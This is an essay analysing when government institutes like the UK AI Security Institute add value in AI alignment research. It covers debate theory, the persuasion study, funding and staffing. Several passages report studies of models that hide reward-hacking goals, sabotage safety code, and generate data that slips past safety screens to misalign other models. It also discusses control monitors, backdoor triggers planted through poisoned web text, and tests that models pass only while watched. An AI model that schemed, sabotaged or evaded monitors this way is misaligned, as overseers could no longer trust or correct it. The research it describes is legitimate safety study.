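Delaney and colleagues made a forecast specific enough to check, and it was least accurate about model organisms. In March 2025, six months after the forecast, Anthropic published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, for which researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who hadn't been told this then investigated the model, and three worked it out. That June, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI trained models to give bad advice in one narrow field and studied why they began to misbehave in others. In November, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* described a model that had learned to cheat on real training tasks. When researchers asked it to help with code for safety research, it tried to sabotage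 the work 12% of the time.

Labs continued to do alignment research in 2026. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of the o3 model from different stages of training and taught each one that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers another. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) reports that later versions more often chose the behavior the grader favored. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen but still make a small model misaligned, and Claude succeeded when given enough attempts.

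The forecast was hedged. It noted that Anthropic had pioneered model organisms and might continue "even if it seems to be against the incentives of AI companies in general". It also deliberately left out the values of companies' staff and leaders, because their effect on research decisions was unclear. That omission probably mattered a lot. The forecast also seems to have underrated the commercial value of the work. A lab that wants to know whether its monitoring catches a deceptive model needs a deceptive model to test it on, and models that cheat on coding tasks are bad products.

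Suppose that in September 2024 a ministry had read only the headline forecast and estimated a 20% chance that anyone else would build and audit a model with a hidden goal by 2027. If it had then set up its own project with an independent 70% chance of success, it would have calculated that the project raised the overall chance from 20% to 76%. Anthropic had done the work by March 2025, so the ministry would have added nothing to that result.

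Multi-agent safety is a less clear case, because the labs now run large teams of agents and need those teams to work. In November 2026, Anthropic published *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. A company has much less reason to study how its agents interact with another company's, since it controls only one side and can blame the other company when something goes wrong. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), from Google DeepMind, addressed that problem but proposed rules for markets of agents rather than testing real ones. The 2024 analysis may therefore still be right about multi-agent problems where the harm falls on outsiders.

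Safety by design looks like the clearest case of lasting neglect by the labs, which still build on their existing methods. But the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, had already committed £59 million to one version of the idea when Delaney and colleagues made their forecast. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to pursue another version, with about $30 million from philanthropists.

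Control research, which assumes a model may be misaligned, had no lab papers in the 2024 count either. Delaney and colleagues left it off their list because they thought labs would take it up if outsiders showed it was promising. Redwood Research developed the approach with philanthropic money, and by 2025 Google DeepMind had endorsed it. A government that wanted to fund control research in 2024 would have needed to know about both the donors and the labs to estimate what its funding could add.

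The most accurate forecasts of neglect relied on a specific cause that still applies, such as the difficulty of assigning blame between companies. Forecasts based on a general sense that labs would find a topic unattractive did poorly. Since labs can change direction within months, a government that funds a neglected topic would be wise to pay in stages and check each year who else has started working on it.

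### AISI's study of persuasion

AISI's study of political persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025, may be one of the better examples of a government institute answering a neglected question. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with statements on a political issue before and after talking with one of 19 AI models. In the treatment group, the researchers told the model to argue for a particular side. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the treatment group's final opinions with those of a control group whom no model had tried to persuade.

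GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

The study found that model scale and personalisation had fairly small effects on persuasion, although many people had worried that the largest models would become irresistible, or that models would use personal details to find each voter's weak spot. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training added about 1.6 percentage points of persuasion, and personalisation added 0.4. Later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released months apart, differed by 3.5 points.

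The researchers also trained a second model to predict how far each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn the chatbot produced at least 12 replies, and the system used the one the second model scored highest. This raised the effect of a small open model, which could run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, and made it as persuasive as a much larger commercial model.

The models persuaded people mostly by presenting facts, or claims that looked like facts. Models told to concentrate on information moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model making more and more claims may run out of reliable ones. It also warns that people outside an experiment may not sit through long political discussions with a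 chatbot.

Most of this is research on misuse, since the models argued for the side they were assigned. The loss of accuracy is closer to an alignment problem, because nobody asked for false claims and they became more common as the researchers selected for something else. A lab that trains a chatbot to keep customers or win sales could produce the same side effect without noticing.

The labs had good reasons to leave the study to others. It earns no revenue, compares rival products, and could have shown that the best-selling models were the most dangerous. The universities' position is less clear. Five of the paper's ten authors worked at AISI, two of them also at Oxford, and the other five came from Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. The study used no secrets or legal powers, and ran on open models and commercial ones that anybody can pay to use.

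Universities were also studying the question on their own. At Yale, Sekhon and Wang (2025) ran two survey experiments and a simulation to test whether chatbots persuade voters more cheaply than ordinary campaigning. Argyle (2025) called language models an "extremely cost-efficient tool" for testing approaches to political persuasion, because they can fill the role of a well-trained actor in an experiment.

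AISI mostly added scale. The estimated effect of personalisation was 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. A similar study a tenth of the size would have had an interval about three times as wide, from roughly −0.2 to 1.1. That would have been enough to rule out a large effect, but not to show whether personalisation helped at all. The bigger sample also let the researchers compare 19 models and eight styles of argument in one design, whereas separate small studies would have used different methods and been hard to combine.

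### What holds back research with human participants

Studies with many participants are expensive. If each participant in the persuasion study cost £3, including the recruitment platform's fees, the participants alone would have cost about £230,000, or roughly $300,000. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about why so few studies in the field involve people. One interviewee had to abandon a planned experiment on how people work with AI, also estimated to cost $300,000, after losing a major grant. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000.

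On a scale from 0 to 4, the researchers rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle, at 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3 and difficulty finding participants at 1.8. Career worries averaged only 0.9, although a few interviewees said supervisors discouraged them from working with people at all. One said a colleague who ran large studies of people just wanted to go back to benchmarks, which take a few months and then are finished.

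Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, and the people who agreed to an interview were probably keener than average on research with human participants. The results still suggest that the obstacles are mostly practical and that a large enough grant would remove them. A university could therefore have led the persuasion study with enough funding, though probably later and with a smaller sample. But a government institute has the advantage that it can keep a team together between projects. AISI has also studied whether people want AI to seem human and whether chatbots misinform voters, and a team that has already solved its recruitment and software problems can start the next study sooner.

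Public funders can also cause this kind of neglect. Bo and colleagues write that some grants programmes, including AISI's own Alignment Project, have mainly sought technical proposals, which discourages people from proposing anything else.

### Paying for research and doing it

Neglect by labs and universities is a reason for someone to fund this research, but the funder need not be a state. Delaney and Guest, in *AI Companies’ Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, call on both governments and philanthropists to fill them, and philanthropists have often been quicker. O'Brien and colleagues report that in early 2025 Coefficient Giving had $40 million to spend and was inviting proposals in 21 areas. The areas included experiments on models that only pretend to be aligned and on whether models can hide dangerous behaviour.

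Governments have the advantage when a question needs more money, or longer funding, than donors will commit. Respondents to the 2025 survey thought several areas important but doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much in them. One was how to draw out knowledge that a model has but doesn't show in its answers. O'Brien and colleagues argue that government is uniquely positioned to direct larger sums to areas like these. A state can promise ten years of funding, but ministers also change their minds, and a topic with few supporters is easy to cut.

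Even then, the state could pay a university to do the work. A non-profit policy manager interviewed by Bo and colleagues thought research on people belongs in universities because they have ethics committees and no product to sell, and funds student fellowships there for that reason. The best argument for doing the persuasion study in-house is probably that AISI had social scientists working alongside engineers who could train large models, which few university departments can afford. That argument is about efficiency, and it would be weaker if public money paid for the same engineers at Oxford.

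### When the government is the interested party

Governments also have reasons to avoid certain questions. A ruling party, for instance, has an interest in knowing how to persuade voters and might prefer to keep the best methods to itself. AISI published its findings with university co-authors, which is a fair safeguard in that case. A milder conflict is financial. In 2025 the British government signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on using AI in public services, which gives it some stake in the companies whose models AISI examines.

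The conflict is sharpest where the government itself wants to use the model. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

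In this dispute the developer and the user intended different things, and alignment research could serve either of them. Suppose an official asks Claude to compile a list of protesters from phone records, and Claude declines. Anthropic's researchers might count the refusal as a success, while a Pentagon tester would count it as a failure. A research team inside the Pentagon would have good reason to study how to remove such refusals. It would have much less reason to ask whether removing them makes the model less trustworthy in other ways. That is a serious possibility, because OpenAI found that the effects of bad training in one narrow field can spread to others. The team would also be unlikely to ask what the people under surveillance would want to know.

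Anthropic is not a neutral judge either, because it chose the restrictions, sells the model, and would like to show that a company can be trusted to set such limits. The labs that accepted the Pentagon's terms have the opposite interest.

Research on these uses therefore needs someone who can get access to the government's systems without answering to the department that runs them. The US Congress tried this with weapons in 1983, when it created a Pentagon office to oversee realistic testing of new weapons independently of the officials who buy them. The office reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. It has produced many unwelcome findings, but it depends on the Pentagon's goodwill for staff, and in May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut it to about half its size.

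A body outside the department would be harder to weaken. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, already has legal rights to see their records and employs people with security clearance. It could commission university researchers to test how a military or surveillance model behaves, and publish what it can of the results. Some experts in the 2025 survey had a similar concern about tools for monitoring AI agents. They wanted more money for this research, but they wanted funders to favour monitoring outside direct government control because the tools could also be used for ordinary surveillance.

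## The objection that government teams duplicate lab and academic work

A sceptic can accept that secrets, legal powers and neglected questions sometimes give the state a role, and still object to much of the alignment research that governments do. On this view, a team like AISI's studies the same questions as labs and universities, but with less money and computing power. Others would have reached its results anyway, and its researchers would otherwise be doing similar work elsewhere. If all of this is true, the team adds almost nothing.

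Nobody prominent seems to have published the whole argument, but several people have held parts of it. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI in December 2023 and later became its chief scientist. At the time, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do fitted better inside a lab, which had the best models and the most computing power. His *Reflections on AISI* (2026), written as he prepared to leave the institute, calls that view "a bad take". OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* makes a weaker version of the argument. It describes labs as uniquely placed for work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but concedes that they have no comparative advantage in many other kinds of useful research.

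Cavanaugh and Camilleri come closest to the complaint about overlap. They see growing competition for AISI from other public bodies and American non-profits, and want it to concentrate on work where it adds unique value. They think it should avoid becoming a research funder, for example. They still want AISI to do research, and suggest it take on one or two underdeveloped subjects, such as ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions.

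In Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025), the AI policy writer Dean Ball wrote that measuring AI's potential for catastrophic harm was "obviously a government function" and that the American institute deserved more money for it. His main concern was malicious use of AI, so someone could agree with him and still think that a government alignment team duplicates the labs' work.

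The claim that the results would have come anyway is harder to attribute than the worry about staff, because people tend to assume it rather than argue for it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) warns that a large international project on AI safety could draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most advanced models, but it does not try to measure that risk.

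### AISI's alignment agenda

The AI Security Institute expects current methods of oversight and control to become unreliable as models improve, so its alignment researchers study how to stop models from attempting harm. They began with honesty because a dishonest model can hide any other flaw, and because an honest model could help with further research without secretly sabotaging it.

Much of the agenda concerns scalable oversight, finding ways to reward good behaviour on tasks too complex for people to judge efficiently. AISI's researchers look for "asymptotic guarantees", or proofs that a model will have some property, such as honesty, once training has converged. A proof like this leaves several gaps. Training may never converge if the model doesn't try enough different strategies. The model may face situations in use that it never faced in training. And a guarantee that holds on average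 still allows an occasional lie, which could be disastrous if people act on it.

In this plan, AISI uses interpretability for a fairly narrow purpose, to search for inputs that would make an apparently well-behaved model act maliciously. Researchers might be able to do that without fully understanding the model's internals. The agenda also covers automated alignment, where AI agents do some of the research. AISI wants to know which problems people can safely hand over to these agents, since even an honest agent can be wrong.

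Labs work on all of these subjects. Irving told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that their plans combine training models to have a good character, using models to help supervise other models, and watching closely for bad behaviour. The methods overlap less, since labs mostly experiment on their best models. Irving worries that none of these experiments involves a superintelligent model, and that behaviour could change abruptly once models pass human ability. Researchers can use a mathematical model to describe that situation before it arrives, though only in simplified form.

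### How the debate results work

AISI's best-known theoretical work is on debate, in which two AI models argue about whether an answer is correct and a person decides who won. Irving proposed it in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, when all three were at OpenAI.

Suppose one model has written a large piece of software, and the other claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step, which relies on a library of existing code. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed, which a person can look up in a minute without reading the rest of the software. The 2018 paper showed that if the debaters were infinitely capable, a judge with limited time could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which includes problems that would take an extremely long time to solve directly.

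The limits of real debaters mattered when Beth Barnes ran debates at OpenAI between people about physics problems, with judges who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible argument containing a mistake that neither side could find. The honest debater could say that there must be a flaw, but not where it was. Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020. A later protocol avoided it by making debaters write out the entire argument in a form people could judge, which gave up much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

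*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the second debater's role. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

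Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If Alice has buried a mistake that neither of them can locate, Bob can give low probabilities to many of her subclaims, and she can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. The central proof shows that Bob, using not much more computation than Alice, can always produce probabilities that she can't tell apart from the truth. An honest Bob therefore wins on average against a dishonest Alice.

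The drawback is that some true arguments lose. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps and Bob rates each at 99%, his ratings imply only a 37% chance that the conclusion is true, even if every step is sound. Alice can be sure of winning only with a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities change slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think requiring stability is reasonable when people's judgements are imprecise, and they prefer rejecting a true argument to accepting a false one.

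The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, so its main theorem failed. Three researchers from Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin found the mistake, corrected it and became co-authors.

The same three then worked with Jonah Brown-Cohen of DeepMind on a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a claim that is true if most of the papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice states that 66 are in favour. If she is lying about the majority, at most 49 are in favour, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and have about a one-in-four chance of finding a false one. If Alice had said 50 of 99, a single false statement would be enough to change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The new protocol therefore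 lets Bob object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

The debate continues in the same way on whichever statement Bob picks. With three levels like this one, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim that a person can recognise. Running about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching Alice, whereas checking the full argument would mean checking nearly a million claims.

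Under this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. The earlier protocol worked only on average, and Bob's winning strategy depended on Alice's. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that returns verdicts. Further progress will probably require research on how people judge.

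### How far AISI repeated other people's work

The prover-estimator paper had six authors, and only Irving did the work at AISI. Two of the others were at DeepMind, and had written the earlier protocol with him when he also worked there. So AISI studied the same question as a lab, but nobody did the work twice, because it was a single project and one of its authors had moved to a government job.

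That makes it harder to argue that the result needed the state. DeepMind already had people working on the problem, the university authors corrected the theorem, and the stronger protocol of October 2026 has no AISI author. AISI may well have made the first result happen sooner, but the others would probably have reached it eventually.

Researchers elsewhere are also testing whether debate works in practice. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes an experiment that recorded judges' beliefs before the debate, to separate what they learned from what they already knew. Debate helped human judges but not weaker AI ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) has a more encouraging result for weak judges, as its title suggests. The September paper *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes that a debater who tells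 only the truth can still influence how the judge interprets it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should concentrate on learning, because a winning honest strategy is no use if training never finds it. AISI's own agenda lists several of these questions, none of which requires a government.

AISI has a better claim to being early in control research, although Redwood Research started first. Irving recalls that no developer had control measures when the institute began this work, so AISI's researchers had to invent defences and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring systems as control measures.

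### The Alignment Project

AISI also pays outside researchers to do alignment research. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund with more than £15 million and up to £5 million of cloud computing credits from Amazon. The fund's backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic (the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists them all). OpenAI later added £5.6 million, and Microsoft and others joined. In its first round the fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*.

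The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications for funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. One went to economists led by Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, who study how rules and incentives affect behaviour and want to apply this to AI systems. They will study, for example, what happens when a system deliberately forgets things. Another went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are developing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. This could make it easier to predict what kind of model the method will produce.

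Grants like these probably took little from existing alignment research, because they brought in people from economics and physics. OpenAI's contribution is also some evidence that the labs don't plan to do this work themselves, though £5.6 million is little enough that OpenAI might have given it for the publicity alone. The case is less certain for LawZero, which won a grant for its "Scientist AI" but already had philanthropic backing.

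Whether the state should fund this research depends a lot on the year. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Coefficient Giving, then the largest philanthropic funder in the field, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project's first round was worth about three times as much. In 2026, Coefficient Giving awarded $160 million to a single organisation, six weeks after their first conversation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's advice against becoming a research funder would have been poor in 2025, but it looks better now. AISI promised a second round for the summer of 2026 but has since said it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year.

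AISI could find out how much the fund added simply by asking what became of the about 40 shortlisted proposals it turned down. If most of those researchers found other money and did the work anyway, most of the winners would probably have done so too. The rejected proposals were presumably a little weaker, so the comparison would tend to overstate what the fund added.

### Money, staff and computing power

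The $160 million went to Resolution, a non-profit that Irving and other researchers from AISI's alignment team founded in 2026 with Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Resolution does much the same kind of research as AISI, so it is useful to compare their resources.

| | AISI | Resolution | Leading labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £66m in 2025–26, then £60m a year planned to 2029–30; a further £120m announced in October 2026 | $160m (about £119m), of which $52m depends on hiring and computing needs | About $5bn on computing for research and development at OpenAI in 2024 |
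| Staff | More than 100 technical staff across all subjects | Approaching 30 in total, with a target of 40 to 80 | Thousands, only a small share of them in alignment |
| Pay | £105,000 to £145,000 for the head of a small research team | Above the norm for non-profits and universities, but without lab-style shares | More than $300,000 plus shares for alignment researchers at Anthropic in 2025 |

The figure for AISI's planned budget is from its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT (2025)), which describes the budget as enough to maintain current operations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the extra £120 million. The staff figure is from DSIT's annual report, and the salary is from an advertisement for a *Sub Team Lead* in control research. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*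 sets out the terms of its grant, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* gives Resolution's size after a couple of months. The estimate of OpenAI's spending, from the research group Epoch AI, is two years old, and the companies are much larger now.

Even so, OpenAI spent more than 50 times AISI's 2025–26 budget on research computing alone. A fairer comparison would be with the labs' alignment teams, but the labs don't publish what those teams receive. If OpenAI's alignment teams had used 5% of that computing power, their share would have been worth $250 million, nearly three times AISI's whole budget, which also has to cover work on cyber attacks, biology and persuasion. The gap in chips is similar. AISI has priority access to Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia processors. By mid-2025, Elon Musk's xAI had around 200,000 in one cluster.

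### Which research depends on scale

Government teams do have far fewer resources, but how much this matters depends on the subject. Irving lists only a few kinds of work that go most smoothly inside a lab, including research that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the internals of the best models. Studying how deception develops as a leading model learns to do month-long tasks would need both.

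Other important work has needed few resources. Barnes found the obfuscated arguments problem using human debaters and a set of physics questions, without any large models. A handful of people who knew complexity theory proved the theorems about debate. Irving thinks researchers in labs come to see the work their employers do best as the most important, and that he once did too.

AI systems that do research are changing this. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automation, which will require a lot of computing power. When it launched in June 2026, it cited AI's refutation of one of Paul Erdős's geometry conjectures as a sign that models could contribute to theory. Models have gone much further in mathematics since then. If the speed of theoretical work comes to depend on how many AI agents a team can afford, AISI will be at a disadvantage in theory as well as in experiments.

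Access to the best models could become an even bigger problem. Resolution warns that labs may not share unreleased models with outside groups that lack strong security, and may not always be free to share them. A government institute has some advantage because it can offer better security than most non-profits, but AISI still went 17 days without new American models, so the advantage isn't dependable.

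People still have to choose what to prove, and Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. In the prover-estimator paper, for example, a computer could have caught the false theorem, but someone then had to find a definition of stability that made the theorem true and still described the arguments people care about. For now, a small team with good judgement can compete with a large one at this kind of work, though nobody knows how long that will last.

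### Where AISI's researchers came from, and where they went

AISI's senior staff came largely from the organisations that critics think it duplicates. Irving had worked at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind. AISI says that he and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had run OpenAI's governance team. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, was an exception, having been chief AI officer at GCHQ. AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, for a team that studies the inner workings of models, lists colleagues from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Recruiters tend to name the most impressive employers, so this is weak evidence about the rest of the technical staff.

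For the most senior people, then, the concern Ho and co-authors raised is justified. It may understate the loss to alignment research, because a government gives its experts other things to do. Irving estimates that when he started at AISI, he spent about 80% of his technical advising on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. By the end, he was spending only about 20% on alignment and the rest on advising teams across the institute. That may have been an excellent use of his time, since ministers need good advice, but it meant that a leading alignment researcher worked on alignment only part-time.

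The most direct evidence that these researchers would do similar work elsewhere is that several now do. Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts left for Resolution in 2026 with other members of the alignment team, and took much of the theoretical agenda with them.

They might not have been doing it in 2024 if AISI had never existed. Resolution says that no large organisation for alignment theory existed before it, and that the experience of AISI's team working with Timaeus was one of the main reasons for founding it. AISI may therefore have helped create the employer that has made part of its own work less necessary. That would be a contribution that a minister looking at AISI's list of publications could easily miss.

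AISI still has alignment work of its own. In early 2026 it was recruiting for an Alignment Red Team, which its *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement describes as looking for misalignment in leading models and trying to explain it. This work is closer to the testing that Ball thinks governments should do, and relies more on AISI's access to models.

Non-profits compete for the same people. Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers, and that it doesn't currently plan to train beginners who need a lot of supervision.

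### Checking results from interested parties

One reply to this objection is that repeating a study can be valuable, particularly when whoever did it first wanted a certain answer. Suppose we think a lab's new training method has a 50% chance of stopping models from deceiving people, and the lab then announces that it does. The lab would report success 95% of the time if the method works, but still 40% of the time if it doesn't, because it can choose which tests to publish. The announcement should therefore raise our estimate that the method works from 50% to about 70%.

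Now suppose a government team repeats the study, with a 90% chance of confirming a method that works and a 10% chance of confirming one that doesn't. If it reports success, our estimate rises to about 96%, a gain of 25 percentage points. If the first result had come from a disinterested group with a 10% false-positive rate, our estimate would already have been 90%, and the same replication would have added only 8 points.

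The calculation assumes that the government team's errors are independent of the lab's. If the government team uses the lab's tests, and those tests miss a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test, both teams will be wrong. The government team also needs the same model as the lab. If it repeats the study on a smaller open model and the method fails, the lab can reasonably reply that the method needs a better model.

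AISI is more independent than a lab's own staff, but not completely independent. It relies on companies for access, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon all contribute to the Alignment Project. OpenAI says its £5.6 million grant has no influence on which projects the fund selects. That is probably true, but the fund's managers might still hesitate to pay for an attack on OpenAI's favourite method if they hoped for another grant.

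Independence doesn't require a government either. University researchers found the error in a theorem by AISI and DeepMind, and nobody had a commercial interest in that theorem.

### Parallel approaches

In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson explained why it can make sense to pay several teams to solve the same problem. He was writing about research and development, much of it military, where early estimates of cost and performance were often badly wrong. If nobody can tell at the start which design is best, and the early stages are cheap, a sponsor can save time and money by developing several designs at once and dropping the worse ones as evidence comes in.

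As in the earlier probability example, a weaker team helps most when its approach is different. Suppose a lab expects to solve a problem in six years and a government team expects to solve it in eight, and the errors in both estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of two years. If the errors are independent, adding the government team brings the expected date of the first solution forward by about five months. If the teams think alike, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the gain is less than three weeks.

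AISI's early theoretical work was different enough from the labs' experiments for this argument to apply. Resolution believes that safety research at the labs has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and Irving blames this partly on culture and groupthink. Both have an obvious interest in saying so, but OpenAI also wants outsiders to do "uncorrelated" work in case today's methods stop working. However, AISI often hires from the labs, which tends to make its work more like theirs.

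Nelson's argument also requires someone to work out which designs are doing badly. Nobody can compare two alignment methods as well as engineers can compare two engines on a test stand, so a sponsor could fund five approaches for years without learning which to drop. Running them in parallel would still raise the chance that one of them works, but people might not know which one to use.

### Publishing what labs keep private

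A government team can publish findings that a company would rather keep private, as AISI did with its persuasion study. This is a good reason to repeat work that a lab has already done in secret. If a lab knows that a popular safety method fails but doesn't disclose it, a government team that duplicates the research can make the result public.

In practice, governments keep secrets too. Irving writes that much of AISI's influence on policy happens behind the scenes, and the institute has to stay on good terms with the companies that give it access to their models. Resolution's founders chose to stay outside the labs partly because they "might need to yell" if alignment turned out to be very hard. They plan to publish openly and quickly by default, after checking for findings that could help someone do harm. A civil servant is freer to speak than an OpenAI employee, but probably less free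 than a professor or the staff of a well-funded non-profit.

### Duplication that these replies don't excuse

Some duplication is wasteful. Former lab researchers at a government institute who use a lab's method on smaller models are unlikely to find anything the lab missed. A published result that several independent groups have confirmed doesn't need another confirmation from a government team. A training method whose faults appear only at full scale is a poor subject for an institute that can't afford full-scale training, even if the method is important.

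Accidental duplication is harder to prevent because labs seldom publish their failures. A government team that repeats one can at least help others by publishing the result. If it moves on without publishing, as researchers usually do, the next team will make the same mistake.

Governments can also duplicate one another. There are now more than ten institutes, and a second one that tests the same model with the same methods adds much less independent scrutiny than the first did. AISI has helped to reduce this waste by giving away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so that other countries don't have to build their own. Several national institutes already use it, including the American one. But a fault in Inspect could distort all their results at once, so it would be worth funding at least one institute to use something else.

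## Five research proposals put to the test

Suppose a government institute much like AISI receives five research proposals in December 2026. It has skilled staff and good relations with the labs, but no legal power over them. The proposals are invented, though each resembles work that people have already suggested or begun.

- The debate project would develop new theory of how people can supervise debates between AI models when human judges make predictable mistakes, such as trusting the more fluent side. The AI Security Institute lists this among the problems that researchers must solve before anyone can use such methods in practice.
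- The tampering project would look for hidden triggers in models that government departments use. An intelligence agency believes that a hostile service has planted doctored documents on websites from which AI developers collect text.
- The training-records project would compare saved copies of models and records of their rewards from four labs, to find out when models start to game their rewards.
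- The deference study would follow 4,000 people for five years. Each year they would solve problems with advice from an AI model, some of it wrong, and researchers would count how often they followed the bad advice.
- The repeat would check a lab's announcement that its new model is aligned, by rerunning the lab's tests and adding new ones.

The institute asks the same five questions about each proposal. What does the project need that researchers elsewhere lack? Who else could get it? How much later would the result arrive if the state stayed out? What other work would the project displace? Could people use the result and check it?

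### What public funders ask now

Some public funders already ask whether a project needs their money. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, which closed in August 2025 according to Contracts Finder (2025), offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI safety and security. On its *Grants* page, the institute asked for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". In its announcement, DSIT (2025) promised only to give such work priority.

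Innovate UK, which funds research by British businesses, takes a similar approach with its Smart grants. Under UKRI's *Smart Assessor Scoring Guidance* (2023), assessors give the lowest mark if the applicant offers no justification for public funding or if "the project could be self-funded".

ARIA also considers which technologies others are funding or developing. Its *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026), for research on secure interactions between AI agents, requires projects to differ from those technologies and applicants to disclose any money they have secured for a similar project. In *Nature Computes Better Round 1 Generic Feedback* (2024), from an earlier ARIA programme, reviewers wanted more evidence of this difference in areas where other funding existed.

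It is easier to show that an applicant needs a grant than to show that the result is additional, meaning that no one would have produced it otherwise. A university group may truthfully say that it can't start without public money even when a lab is about to publish the same result. ARIA's requirement is closer to a test of additionality, but applicants supply much of the evidence and have a strong incentive to describe their work as unique.

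AISI's larger fund, the Alignment Project, does not include additionality in its published criteria. According to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, assessors consider whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver it. The repeat would do badly on innovation, since AISI wants work that goes "beyond incremental improvements". The deference study would be too long, because AISI expects most projects to last six months to two years. Other members of the funding coalition may use their own criteria, so some could still consider additionality.

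Neither ARIA nor the Alignment Project asks what the researchers would otherwise be doing. ARIA usually prefers the key people to spend at least half their time on a project, and ideally 80%. This is a sensible way to check their commitment, but it also means they have to give up more of their other work.

Governments often cite comparative advantage when describing their research priorities. According to the White House's *Fiscal Year 2028 RD Priorities Memorandum* (2026), the federal government has an advantage over industry in work whose payoffs are "long-horizon, broadly distributed, and difficult to realize privately". The AI Security Institute gives weight to solutions "best delivered by a government backed research organisation". The deference study fits the American description well, but a foundation can wait as long for results as a government can.

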